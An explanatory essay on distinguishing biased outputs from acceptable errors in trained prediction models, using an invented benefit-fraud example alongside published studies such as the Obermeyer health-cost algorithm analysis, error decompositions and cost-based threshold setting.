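# Telling Biased Outputs from Acceptable Errors in the Predictions of Trained Models

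## How a trained model makes errors and how they are counted

A trained model is a computer program that makes predictions using a rule derived from past cases rather than rules a person wrote. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients are at risk, and benefit agencies to pick out claims that may be fraudulent. Every such model makes some wrong predictions about people. Suppose a benefit agency's model marks a claimant as a likely fraudster, the agency stops her payments while it checks, and she turns out to be honest. Someone then has to decide whether the mistake is a sign of bias, meaning roughly that the model works worse for people like her without a good reason, or an ordinary error of the kind the agency expected when it started using the model.

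Her file looks the same in either case. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know how the model produces a flag, how often it is wrong, and which people it is wrong about.

### From records to a flag

A model of this kind takes in recorded facts about a person, called features, such as income, household size and the date of the last change of address. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to fit the known outcomes of past cases as closely as it can. The trained model then gives each new person a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the person's record looks more like those of past cases that had the property being predicted.

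The agency then picks a threshold, the score above which it acts, and this turns the score into a yes-or-no prediction. The textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the reason for this design in its chapter *Classification*. If one knew how common the property is among people with exactly the same features, the rule with the fewest errors would flag everyone for whom that frequency is above one half. If wrong flags cost more than missed cases, the cut-off moves up. (How an agency should weigh those costs is a separate matter.)

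Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model like this on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model estimates the probability of fraud from claim data, and high-risk requests go to an employee who approves or declines them. The city of Amsterdam built a similar model for welfare applications, which the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. That model used 15 features and sent every application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. A flag is not a refusal in either system, but Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, so a wrong flag did harm even when a human later corrected it.

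### Counting the errors

A yes-or-no prediction has four possible outcomes. In fraud screening, a true positive is a fraudulent claimant the model flags, and a false negative is one it misses. A false positive is an honest claimant the model flags, and a true negative is one it does not flag.

In this invented example, a model screens 10,000 benefit claimants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. Investigators later establish the truth about every claimant, which no real agency could afford to do.

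| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent and flagged (true positives) | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Fraudulent and missed (false negatives) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest and flagged (false positives) | 760 | 228 | 988 |
| Honest and left alone (true negatives) | 6,840 | 1,672 | 8,512 |
| Base rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
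| False positive rate | 10% | 12% | 10.4% |
| Precision | 29.6% | 26.0% | 28.8% |

The base rate is the share of people in a group who have the property being predicted, in this case committing fraud. It is 5% in both groups (400 of 8,000 people in group A and 100 of 2,000 in group B). The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent people whom the model misses, which is also the same in both groups, at 20% (80 of 400 and 20 of 100). The false positive rate is the share of honest people whom the model wrongly flags, which is 10% in group A (760 of 7,600) and 12% in group B (228 of 1,900).

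Precision is the share of flagged people who really have the property. People often confuse it with the false positive rate because both depend on the number of wrong flags. Here the model flags 1,388 people, 988 of whom are honest. About 71% of flagged people are therefore honest, which makes the precision about 29%. The false positive rate is the share of honest people who get flagged, and for the same model on the same day it is about 10%. An agency can make the system sound much better or worse by choosing which of these figures to print in its annual report.

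The overall error rate is of limited use. The model is wrong about 1,088 people, or 10.9%. A program that flagged nobody would be wrong about only 500, or 5%, but would catch no fraud. *Classification* makes the same point with a worthless predictor that is nearly always right about any given person because it always forecasts no fatal traffic accident.

An identity connects these rates. Carnegie Mellon University's *lecture 22* credits it to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova:

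false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

In the invented example the base rate and the false negative rate are the same for both groups, so the higher false positive rate in group B has to come with lower precision there. Where base rates differ, the two measures can point in opposite directions, and quoting only one of them can make a model look harsher on either group. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model used in Amsterdam wrongly flagged 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, against 25.86% of the Dutch ones. But 39.60% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, against 33.33% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. The published figures imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones in that dataset, and by the identity this difference accounts for the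 reversal.

Real agencies also struggle to fill in the table. Precision needs only the flagged cases, which somebody investigates anyway. The false positive rate needs the number of honest people among those whom nobody investigated. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the British system, reports how likely each group was to be flagged and how often a human reviewer then confirmed the fraud. Neither figure is a false positive rate. DWP does send a random control group to its reviewers alongside the flagged requests, and finds the model around three times as good at identifying fraud risk as random selection. (The invented model, with 28.8% precision against a 5% base rate, does nearly six times as well as chance.)

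### Scores and groups

A score is calibrated when it agrees with observed frequencies, so that about 30% of all the people scored 30% have the property. Calibration describes everyone who received a score, taken together, so *Classification* warns against reading the score as one person's own chance of being a fraudster. A score can also be calibrated overall without being calibrated within each group. Suppose 32% of the group A claimants scored 30% were fraudulent, but only 22% of those in group B. If there were four such claimants in group A for every one in group B, the overall rate would still be 30%, but the score would overstate the risk for the group B claimants who received it.

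The groups that matter most are usually defined by protected characteristics, and the law forbids certain differences in treatment based on these traits. DWP lists the nine in Britain's Equality Act 2010 as race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. United States law recognises a partly different set, including race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth. Groups A and B in the example differ in one protected characteristic, and the arithmetic is the same for any of them.

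A model can still use information about the characteristic after it is deleted from the data, because other features may act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about it. A single proxy can be very weak. For example, visits to the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female when the chapter was written, far too small to classify anyone by. But a whole browsing history contains many such proxies, and together they can identify a person's gender with high accuracy. A model trained without the gender column can therefore compute nearly the same thing as a model trained with it. The 15 features in Amsterdam's model did not explicitly include gender or racial background, but its designers knew that some of them might be proxies for such traits.

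### Why a good model still errs

Suppose 100 claimants have identical records, each showing a fall in earnings, a recent move and a form sent in late. Thirty of them are hiding a job, and the other 70 have simply lost hours at work. The model has to give all 100 the same score, and the best score it can give is 30%. If the threshold is below 30%, the model flags the 70 honest claimants, and if it is above 30%, the model misses the 30 fraudulent ones. A better algorithm would not help, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups.

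Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call such people "observationally identical" and split a model's expected squared error into two parts. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with the same features. Learning error is the distance between the model's score and the true average for those people. For yes-or-no outcomes *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026) derives the split in this form, where r is the true frequency among people with the same features and p is the model's score:

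expected squared error = average of r(1 − r) + average of (p − r)²

For the 100 claimants r is 0.3, so the first term is 0.21 for any model. A model that scored them at 0.5 would add a second term of 0.04. Better training can reduce the second term to zero, but only a change to the task, such as recording something new about people, can reduce the first.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a long-running American survey to find out where irreducible error comes from. Hundreds of researchers had already tried, with little success, to predict the children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 features recorded up to age 9. Some causes were events that happened after the last measurement. One boy's grades collapsed in the one term when he attended online school from the basement, where he played video games. The survey could have recorded other causes but had not, such as the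 elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school each morning. It had recorded others too coarsely. A girl whose mother sometimes threw her out of the house had ticked "not very close", the lowest answer available. Later events should matter less in fraud detection, because the fraud has usually happened by the time a model is used to detect it, but missing and coarse records matter just as much.

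Adding features does not easily fix this, because each one multiplies the number of possible records and leaves fewer past cases of each to learn from. A very large dataset does not guarantee accuracy either. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) had 147 researchers predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. The best model built on population registers had about four million people to learn from. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, and only 55% of the people it identified as future parents had a child. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

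To estimate how much of the error was due to chance, the same researchers simulated a population in which conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure were partly random, and tested how well a model could predict outcomes there. On a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found, where 1 is perfect, the ceiling for the register data was between 0.88 and 0.96. The best real model scored 0.59. Chance in reproduction therefore accounts for some of the shortfall, but most of it comes from imperfect data and methods or from other kinds of luck. Some error is unavoidable, but an agency that cites this to defend a wrong flag has not shown that the particular error was unavoidable.

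### The expected error rate

A model's errors on its training data are a poor guide to its errors on new cases, because training fits the model to accidental patterns in that data as well as real ones. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* reports that, in medicine, performance often appears excellent on the development data and much lower on a separate dataset, even one from the same population. Developers therefore hold back part of the data from training and count the model's errors on that part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. The count gives the expected error rate, which is an estimate of the share of new cases the model will get wrong.

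If a team tests thousands of models on the same held-out cases and keeps the best, that model's score will be partly luck and will overstate how well it predicts new cases. This was a serious risk for Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), who trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*. They used separate data to train the models, choose among them and measure the chosen one. They also kept half of the families out of all three steps for a final check.

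Even a careful estimate holds only under the conditions of the test. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives three reasons to expect a different result elsewhere: populations differ, ways of measuring differ, and both change over time. If the invented model were used where half of all claimants are fraudulent, and its false positive and false negative rates stayed the same, its precision would rise from 28.8% to 88.5%. A similar change happened in reverse in Amsterdam. Investigators had labelled more than half of the model's training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers in ordinary practice flagged about 7% of the people they dealt with. In a live pilot in 2023, the model flagged too many applicants and was wrong about too many of them.

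The expected error rate also describes a population, whose members do not all face the same risk. A false positive rate of 12% in group B does not mean that each honest person in the group had a 12% chance of being flagged, because a fixed model with a fixed threshold gives the same result every time it is run on the same record. It will flag an honest claimant on every run if her record resembles a typical fraud, and it may never flag her honest neighbour.

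### One of the 228

Ms B is one of the 228 honest claimants in group B whom the model flagged. The agency suspended her payments for six weeks while an investigator checked her bank statements and found nothing wrong. She complains that the model is biased against her group, citing error rates of 12% for group B and 10% for group A. The agency replies that it never expected the model to clear every honest person, and that the same model wrongly flagged 760 people in group A. Both have their figures right, but the table doesn't show whether a model that worked equally well for both groups would have flagged her anyway.

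## Biased outputs and bias in the learning process

When Ms B calls the model biased, she means that it treats honest people in her group worse than honest people in group A. A data scientist at the agency might think she is criticizing the training data, and a statistician might think she is making a claim about averages. All three uses are established, and a model can be biased in one sense but not the others.

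### Uses of the word

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a learning algorithm make predictions for cases outside its training data. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible records, so 10,000 past cases cover less than 1% of them. The algorithm needs an assumption to predict the rest, such as that people with similar records have similar outcomes, or that each feature adds a fixed amount to the risk. Inductive bias is therefore not a fault in itself, though a given assumption may suit one group better than another.

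In statistics, an estimate is biased if it consistently misses the true value in one direction. If a model gives a set of claimants a fraud score of 30% and only 22% of them are fraudulent, its estimate for them has a bias of 8 percentage points. Statistical bias doesn't have to single out any group, because a model could score everybody 8 points too high. It can also be harmless. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives the example of a self-driving car that consistently mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants, which makes no difference as long as the car avoids both equally.

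Bias in the learning process is a skew in the data, labels, model or training, whether or not it shows in the predictions. It can enter the benefit agency's model at several points. The training data may include few members of group B, which leaves the algorithm little to learn from. The labels, meaning the recorded outcomes the model learns to reproduce, may be wrong more often for one group because investigators checked its members more harshly. Aggregation, which means fitting one rule to people for whom the same fact has different meanings, can also introduce bias. For example, frequent moves may be a warning sign in group A but a normal part of seasonal work in group B. Training can add a skew if the algorithm minimises the total number of errors, because group A is four times as large as group B and a one-point improvement in group A therefore reduces that total four times as much.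 After training, the agency may use the model on people unlike those in its data, or its caseworkers may overrule flags for some claimants and not for others.

The choice of features can also introduce bias. In an example from ISO/IEC, a hiring model that favours years of continuous service disadvantages people who left work to care for someone. In an influential 1996 article on bias in computer systems, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society and its institutions, technical bias comes from the design, and emergent bias appears when people use the finished system in circumstances its designers did not plan for.

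### What makes an output biased

Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair if the system denies people something good, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. If a clerk's typing error had put a false address in Ms B's file and triggered the flag, the result would have been unfair to her but not systematic, because the same slip could have happened to anyone. A model that consistently flags people who have hidden income before is systematic, but most people would accept its grounds.

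ISO/IEC defines bias much more broadly, as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others, and counts prediction as a kind of treatment. The definition does not require harm or unfairness. A classifier cannot work without bias in this sense, because treating all subgroups alike would mean giving every case the same label. ISO/IEC therefore uses "bias" for the inputs and building blocks of a system and "unfairness" for its results, and it leaves fairness undefined because fairness depends heavily on social context. For example, a university whose hires include a far larger share of qualified people than the population does is biased in favour of qualifications, but it can still be fair. If it rejected every candidate, it would be unbiased, but qualified candidates would rightly call it unfair.

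The 2021 text is still in use, and Singapore adopted it without changes as Singapore Standards' *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026). A later specification, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), covers techniques for finding and reducing unwanted bias. Europe has its own draft standard, which the German standards institute, DIN, lists as *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). Its scope includes bias that a system's provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification". However, a specification can itself be the source of the problem, and the people who wrote it will then see nothing wrong with a model that meets it exactly.

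Although the vocabularies differ, a complaint like Ms B's has to pass much the same tests. The difference must be systematic, so that it would recur for similar people, and it must be associated with some characteristic, such as belonging to group B. It must also lack an adequate justification. Friedman and Nissenbaum include this last test in "bias", while ISO/IEC considers it under "unfairness". A biased output is therefore a prediction, or pattern of predictions, that is systematically worse for people with some characteristic, without adequate justification.

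Authors disagree about the last condition. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, assume that any difference in error between protected groups is discriminatory, though they concede that in some fields it may not be. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, describes one essay-grading model that consistently marks non-native speakers down and another that grades some of them accurately and others arbitrarily. He calls both fairness violations, without asking whether the second model's designers could have done better. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, by contrast, a gap in error does not prove bias unless someone also shows that the grounds for it are inappropriate.

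In practice this is a dispute about the burden of proof. Ms B can point to a gap if the agency publishes its error rates, but only the agency knows why it chose its features and what alternatives it turned down. If she had to show that the grounds were inappropriate, most gaps would go unexplained. But if every gap counted as bias, the agency could remove the bias by wrongly flagging more people in group A. It seems more workable to make the agency explain a gap, and then to judge the explanation.

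### One agency with four histories

Suppose the agency's investigators spent years checking group B's claims more thoroughly than group A's. The records then contain a larger share of group B's fraud than of group A's, and the model learns to associate fraud with features that are common in group B. It then wrongly flags 12% of the honest people in group B and 10% of those in group A. This skewed process has produced biased outputs, because the agency has no good justification for a gap that comes from its own uneven checks and not from anything the claimants did.

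Now suppose the agency knows about the old practice and corrects for it. It checks a random sample of old claims from both groups with equal care, gives those cases extra weight in training, and tests the new model. Both groups now have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. Some of the training records are still skewed, but honest members of group B are no longer flagged more often than those of group A. ISO/IEC notes that biased inputs do not always result in unfair predictions. An investigator would still have good reason to test the outputs because of the old records, but in this case the outputs pass.

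A sound process can also have unequal results. Suppose the labels are right and both groups are well represented. The model flags 8% of honest claimants with steady earnings and 16% of honest claimants with irregular earnings, whichever group they belong to, because irregular earnings are hard to tell apart from hidden work. A quarter of the honest people in group A have irregular earnings, and half of those in group B do. The false positive rates are then:

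group A: ¾ × 8% + ¼ × 16% = 10%

group B: ½ × 8% + ½ × 16% = 12%

These are the same rates that the skewed records produced, so the rates alone cannot tell an investigator which history is the true one. Whether the outputs are biased now depends on the justification. If a monthly payslip would clear most honest people with irregular earnings, and the agency never asked for one because of the paperwork, its justification is weak. It is much stronger if no record the agency could obtain would help. (One could object that a process with a missing feature is not really sound. ISO/IEC lists missing features among the sources of data bias, so the label "sound" has to be relative to what the agency could reasonably have collected.)

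In the remaining case, the process is sound and the two groups are equally easy to predict. The model still wrongly flags 10% of the honest people in group B, or 190 people. Ms B could be one of them and lose the same six weeks of payments. The agency might well owe her compensation, but her flag would not be evidence of bias against group B.

### Splitting a gap into noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues offer a way to look behind the error rates. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same population and training a model on each one. For people with a given set of features, the optimal prediction is the one that would be right most often if the true frequencies were known. The main prediction is the majority vote of all the trained models. For yes-or-no predictions, the terms then have these meanings:

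- **Noise** is the share of these people for whom even the optimal prediction is wrong.
- **Bias** is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one, and 0 if it does not.
- **Variance** is the share of the models that disagree with the main prediction.

Averaging each quantity over everyone in a group, with weights explained below, gives the group's expected error, meaning its average error across all the training sets that might have been drawn:

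expected error = noise + bias + variance

The gap between two groups therefore splits into three differences:

gap = | (noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B) |

Noise corresponds to what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error, and bias and variance together make up their learning error. The differences can have opposite signs, so two large ones may cancel and leave only a small gap.

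For squared errors the parts simply add up. Yes-or-no predictions need weights, because a model that departs from the optimal prediction will be right about exactly those people for whom the optimal prediction is wrong. Take the 100 claimants with identical records, 30 of whom are fraudulent. With a cut-off of one half, the optimal prediction is not to flag them, so the noise is 0.30. Suppose 80% of the models agree and the other 20% flag everyone. The main prediction is then also not to flag, which makes the bias 0 and the variance 0.20. The weight on the noise is twice the share of models that agree with the optimal prediction, minus one, or 0.6. The expected error is

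0.6 × 0.30 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.38

A direct count gives the same answer, since 80% of the models are wrong about 30 people and 20% are wrong about 70. If 80% of the models had flagged these claimants instead, the bias would be 1 and the weight on the noise would be −0.6. The variance would be subtracted, because the models that disagree with the majority would be more accurate. The sum would be −0.18 + 1 − 0.20 = 0.62.

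"Bias" in this formula is a statistical quantity that concerns whether models of a certain type tend towards the best available prediction. An output can be biased even when this quantity is zero.

The formula also implies that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected errors in both unless someone records more about the people or makes some predictions worse than the best available ones. According to Chen and colleagues, most fairness methods do the latter, offsetting a difference in noise with a difference in bias or variance. The researchers find this hard to defend in fields such as intensive care, where a less accurate prediction may lead to a patient's death, and they would rather spend money on data.

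The choice of what data to collect depends on which difference between the groups is large. Variance is the easiest to estimate. An analyst resamples the training data many times, retrains the model each time and counts how often the predictions for each group change. If they change more for one group, the model probably had too few examples from that group, or the group is more varied, and collecting more examples from it should help.

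Noise is much harder to estimate because, when there are many features, almost no two people have identical records to compare. Approximate methods, such as comparing each person with the most similar people in the data, give bounds that depend on assumptions. Reducing a difference in noise requires new features.

Bias is difficult to measure on its own because the analyst would first need to know the noise. But noise depends on the people and the features, not on the model, so an analyst can train two types of model on the same data and, after allowing for variance, attribute a change in the error gap between groups to bias. This is exact only for squared errors, because with yes-or-no predictions the weight on the noise depends on the model. A large difference in bias between groups suggests that the type of model is too rigid for one of them, such as a straight-line formula where the true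 relationship is curved, and the remedy is to try another type.

Chen and colleagues also fit a learning curve for each group, which describes how error falls as the number of training cases n grows:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

As the amount of data grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the constant error δ, which consists of noise plus any bias that more data cannot remove. δ is hard to estimate from samples of realistic size, so extrapolating from these curves requires some caution.

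The researchers tried the method on three datasets and reached a different diagnosis for each. For book reviews, the diagnosis was a shortage of data. The task was to predict each review's rating from its text, and only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted curves levelled off at almost the same value for both, which suggests no difference in noise. When the researchers held the number of reviews of men's books fixed and added reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, so more reviews of women's books could probably have closed the gap.

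The pattern for income was different. A model trained on census data, without gender as a feature, predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the women who did and 38.8% of the men (false negatives). It also wrongly predicted that 11.1% of the lower-earning men earned more than $50,000, compared with 3.3% of the lower-earning women (false positives). Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. But extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data still gives a gap of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates, the latter roughly the same as the model's existing gap. Nearest-neighbour estimates put the noise between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. Part of this difference arises because about 30% of the men earned over $50,000 but only 10% of the women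 did, so a guess of "no" is right more often for women.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the groups with the widest gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that "manager" may be too coarse a category for women's jobs and that recording finer ones could help, but they did not test this hypothesis.

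The third dataset contained the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients, which a model used to predict who would die in hospital. Its error rates differed between racial and ethnic groups, and sample size alone could not explain the gaps. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate although they made up only about 3% of the data, compared with about 71% for White patients. Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but very different error rates. For notes dealing with cancer, the error rate ranged from 12.3% for Hispanic patients to 30.2% for those recorded as "Other", and more training data seemed unlikely to help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories.

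For the invented agency, this kind of analysis would at least narrow down the explanations. If honest people in group B are wrongly flagged more often because half of them have irregular earnings, adding more group B claimants to the training data won't change the gap, but information from payslips might close it.

### Searching for groups nobody named

Chen and colleagues start from groups that an analyst has already named. If the model fails only for boys who write about one essay topic, comparing boys with girls may show little. Debelak's FairTree searches for such subgroups with a technique that researchers in psychometrics, the science of mental testing, use to find exam questions that are unfairly hard for some test-takers.

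FairTree analyzes the residuals, the differences between predicted and recorded outcomes. To check age, it sorts people from youngest to oldest and keeps a running total of how far each residual lies above or below the average. If the model works equally well at every age, the total stays near zero. If the model scores young people too high, the total climbs through the young ages and falls back afterwards. When the total moves further from zero than chance would explain, FairTree splits the data at the age where it is furthest from zero and reports a difference in bias. It then repeats the procedure with squared residuals to look for a difference in spread, which Debelak calls variance. Before squaring, it subtracts each part's own average so that a shift in the average is not mistaken for a change in spread. It then searches each part of the data in the same way.

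In simulations with 500 cases, this version of FairTree gave the right diagnosis 89% of the time when only bias differed between two groups and 83% of the time when only variance did. When neither differed, it correctly reported no difference 96% of the time. It was less reliable for small minorities. It found the same difference in 91% of trials when the affected group had 100 members, but in only 32% when the group had 50. Correlated characteristics also made the cause harder to identify. When a model marked down essays on one topic and girls and boys tended to choose different topics, FairTree correctly identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of trials.

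Debelak also deliberately distorted the predictions of a census income model, adding a constant error for everyone under 25 and random noise for everyone working more than 55 hours a week. FairTree found both faults and did not flag a decoy feature made of shuffled ages. But with about 9,000 test cases, the faster version labelled each fault as a mixture of bias and variance, probably because even trivial differences are statistically significant in a sample that large. A slower version, which compares the results with thousands of random reshufflings, labelled both correctly. Grouping ages by decade, as analysts often do, moved the apparent boundary from 25 to 35.

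Investigators no longer have to guess the affected group in advance, but "variance" now means something else. Chen and colleagues measure how much predictions change from one training set to another, whereas Debelak measures how widely a single model's errors are spread, including noise. Even a model that gave every claimant exactly the right score would have a residual variance of 0.21 where 30% of claimants are fraudulent and 0.0475 where 5% are. FairTree could therefore report a difference in variance simply because fraud is more common in one group. Debelak suggests collecting more or better data when variance is the problem, but his test does not show whether that should mean more people or more facts about each person.

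### A correct prediction of the wrong thing

Both methods compare predictions with recorded outcomes and assume the records are correct. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in labels from their analysis. The best-known demonstration of how much such bias can matter is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial model in use in American health care. Hospitals and insurers used it to find patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments with doctors. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

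The researchers had the scores, inputs and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. To see how many places Black patients lost as a result, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

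The model did not use race as a feature, and it was good at its task, predicting each patient's medical costs for the following year. Patients with the same score had nearly the same costs regardless of race. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so a calibration check against cost would have shown little wrong.

But cost was a poor measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several likely reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare that keep poorer patients away from clinics, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Whichever reasons mattered most, a model that predicted cost accurately would understate how ill Black patients were.

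Predicting cost had some justification, since the programmes aim partly to save money, cost is easy to find in insurance data, and the whole industry predicted it too. Whether these reasons justify the gap depends on the alternatives, so the researchers trained three new models that used the same features and differed only in their label. The table shows how much of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

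| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions captured almost as much of the avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost, and nearly twice as many of its highest-ranked patients were Black. It did worse on total cost, but these programmes mainly prevent emergencies rather than reduce total cost, and they increase some other kinds of spending. Because this alternative was readily available, the case for using total cost as the label looks weak.

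Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected only a little of the skew. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. An agency that defends its model by saying that a person reviews every flag should be able to show that its reviewers correct more of the skew than these doctors did.

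When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the features or the training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

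None of the tests described so far would have exposed the fault if the analyst had run them on the cost records. A model's error about what really matters has two parts:

prediction − true need = (prediction − recorded outcome) + (recorded outcome − true need)

Held-out test data measure only the first part. In the health model, that part was close to zero for both groups, so the whole problem was in the second. More training data would have made the cost predictions more accurate but would not have changed the second part.

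Fraud records can be biased because investigators may detect more of the fraud in one group than in another. Suppose 5% of claimants in each group commit fraud, but investigators detect 40% of it in group A and 80% of it in group B. The records will show fraud rates of 2% in group A and 4% in group B. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would score group B twice as high on average. Its developers would still find it well calibrated in both groups, because the test cases come from the same records as the training cases.

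Finding such a fault requires a measurement separate from the label. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the cost figures with blood tests and diagnoses. A benefit agency could investigate a random sample of claimants from each group equally thoroughly, without telling the investigators whom the model had flagged. DWP's random control group helps because reviewers see some cases that the model did not choose, but the reviewers may still be quicker to suspect some claimants than others. Ms B's agency avoids this problem only because, in the invented example, its investigators established the truth about all 10,000 claimants, so its gap of two percentage points is a gap in real errors.

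## Deciding what error rate is acceptable

Before the model was used, someone at Ms B's agency should have decided whether false positive rates of 10% and 12% were acceptable. That decision has three parts: how much error to accept overall, how to divide it between flagging honest people and missing frauds, and how much the rates for different groups may differ.

Test data can inform these choices but cannot settle them. The invented model flags about five honest people for every two frauds it catches. A tax office that only wrote to those people asking for one more document could probably accept that. The same error rate seems much worse at Ms B's agency, which stops their income for six weeks. Irreducible error limits how far the overall error rate can fall, and if that minimum is too high, the agency can decide not to use a model for this purpose at all.

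### What each mistake costs

The usual way to set the balance is to put a cost on each kind of mistake. Suppose a claimant has a probability q of being fraudulent. Let C(FP) be the cost of flagging an honest person and C(FN) the cost of missing a fraudulent one, each measured against the right decision for that person. Flagging her is a mistake only if she is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C(FP). Leaving her alone is a mistake only if she is fraudulent, so its expected cost is q × C(FN). Flagging is the cheaper choice when

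q × C(FN) > (1 − q) × C(FP)

which rearranges to

q > C(FP) ÷ [C(FP) + C(FN)]

If the two costs are equal, the threshold is one half. The rule works only if the scores are calibrated.

Suppose an unnecessary investigation uses £150 of staff time, and a missed fraud costs the agency £2,850 more than a caught one. The agency should then investigate anyone whose chance of being fraudulent is above a threshold of 150 ÷ (150 + 2,850), or 5%. This calculation omits the cost to the claimant. If six weeks without payments costs an honest person £800 in late fees, borrowing and missed meals, a wrong flag costs £950 in all, and the threshold rises to 950 ÷ (950 + 2,850), or 25%.

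The difference matters most for people with middling scores. Take 1,000 claimants scored at 15%, of whom 150 are fraudulent and 850 are honest. Missing all the fraud would cost £427,500. With the same model and data, flagging everyone would cost less than that if we count only the agency's wasted investigations (£127,500), but more if we also count the cost to honest claimants (£807,500 in total).

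An agency has an incentive to use the first calculation, since the £800 never appears in its accounts. The second is also open to objection, because it treats a pound lost by one person, usually with little money, as equal to a pound lost from the whole public budget. Someone with no savings may lose her home over a sum that another claimant could borrow from a relative. People who think the state should be especially reluctant to harm the innocent will want a higher threshold than this calculation gives. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If harming one innocent person is counted as ten times as bad as letting one guilty person escape, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, which may suit a criminal conviction but would end most fraud screening.

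The agency can also reduce the cost of a wrong flag. If it kept paying claimants while it checked them, a wrong flag might cost an honest person £50 instead of £800, and the threshold would fall to 200 ÷ 3,050, or 6.6%. It could then investigate many more people while doing each of them much less harm. This may make acceptable an error rate that would be unacceptable if a flag stopped someone's income.

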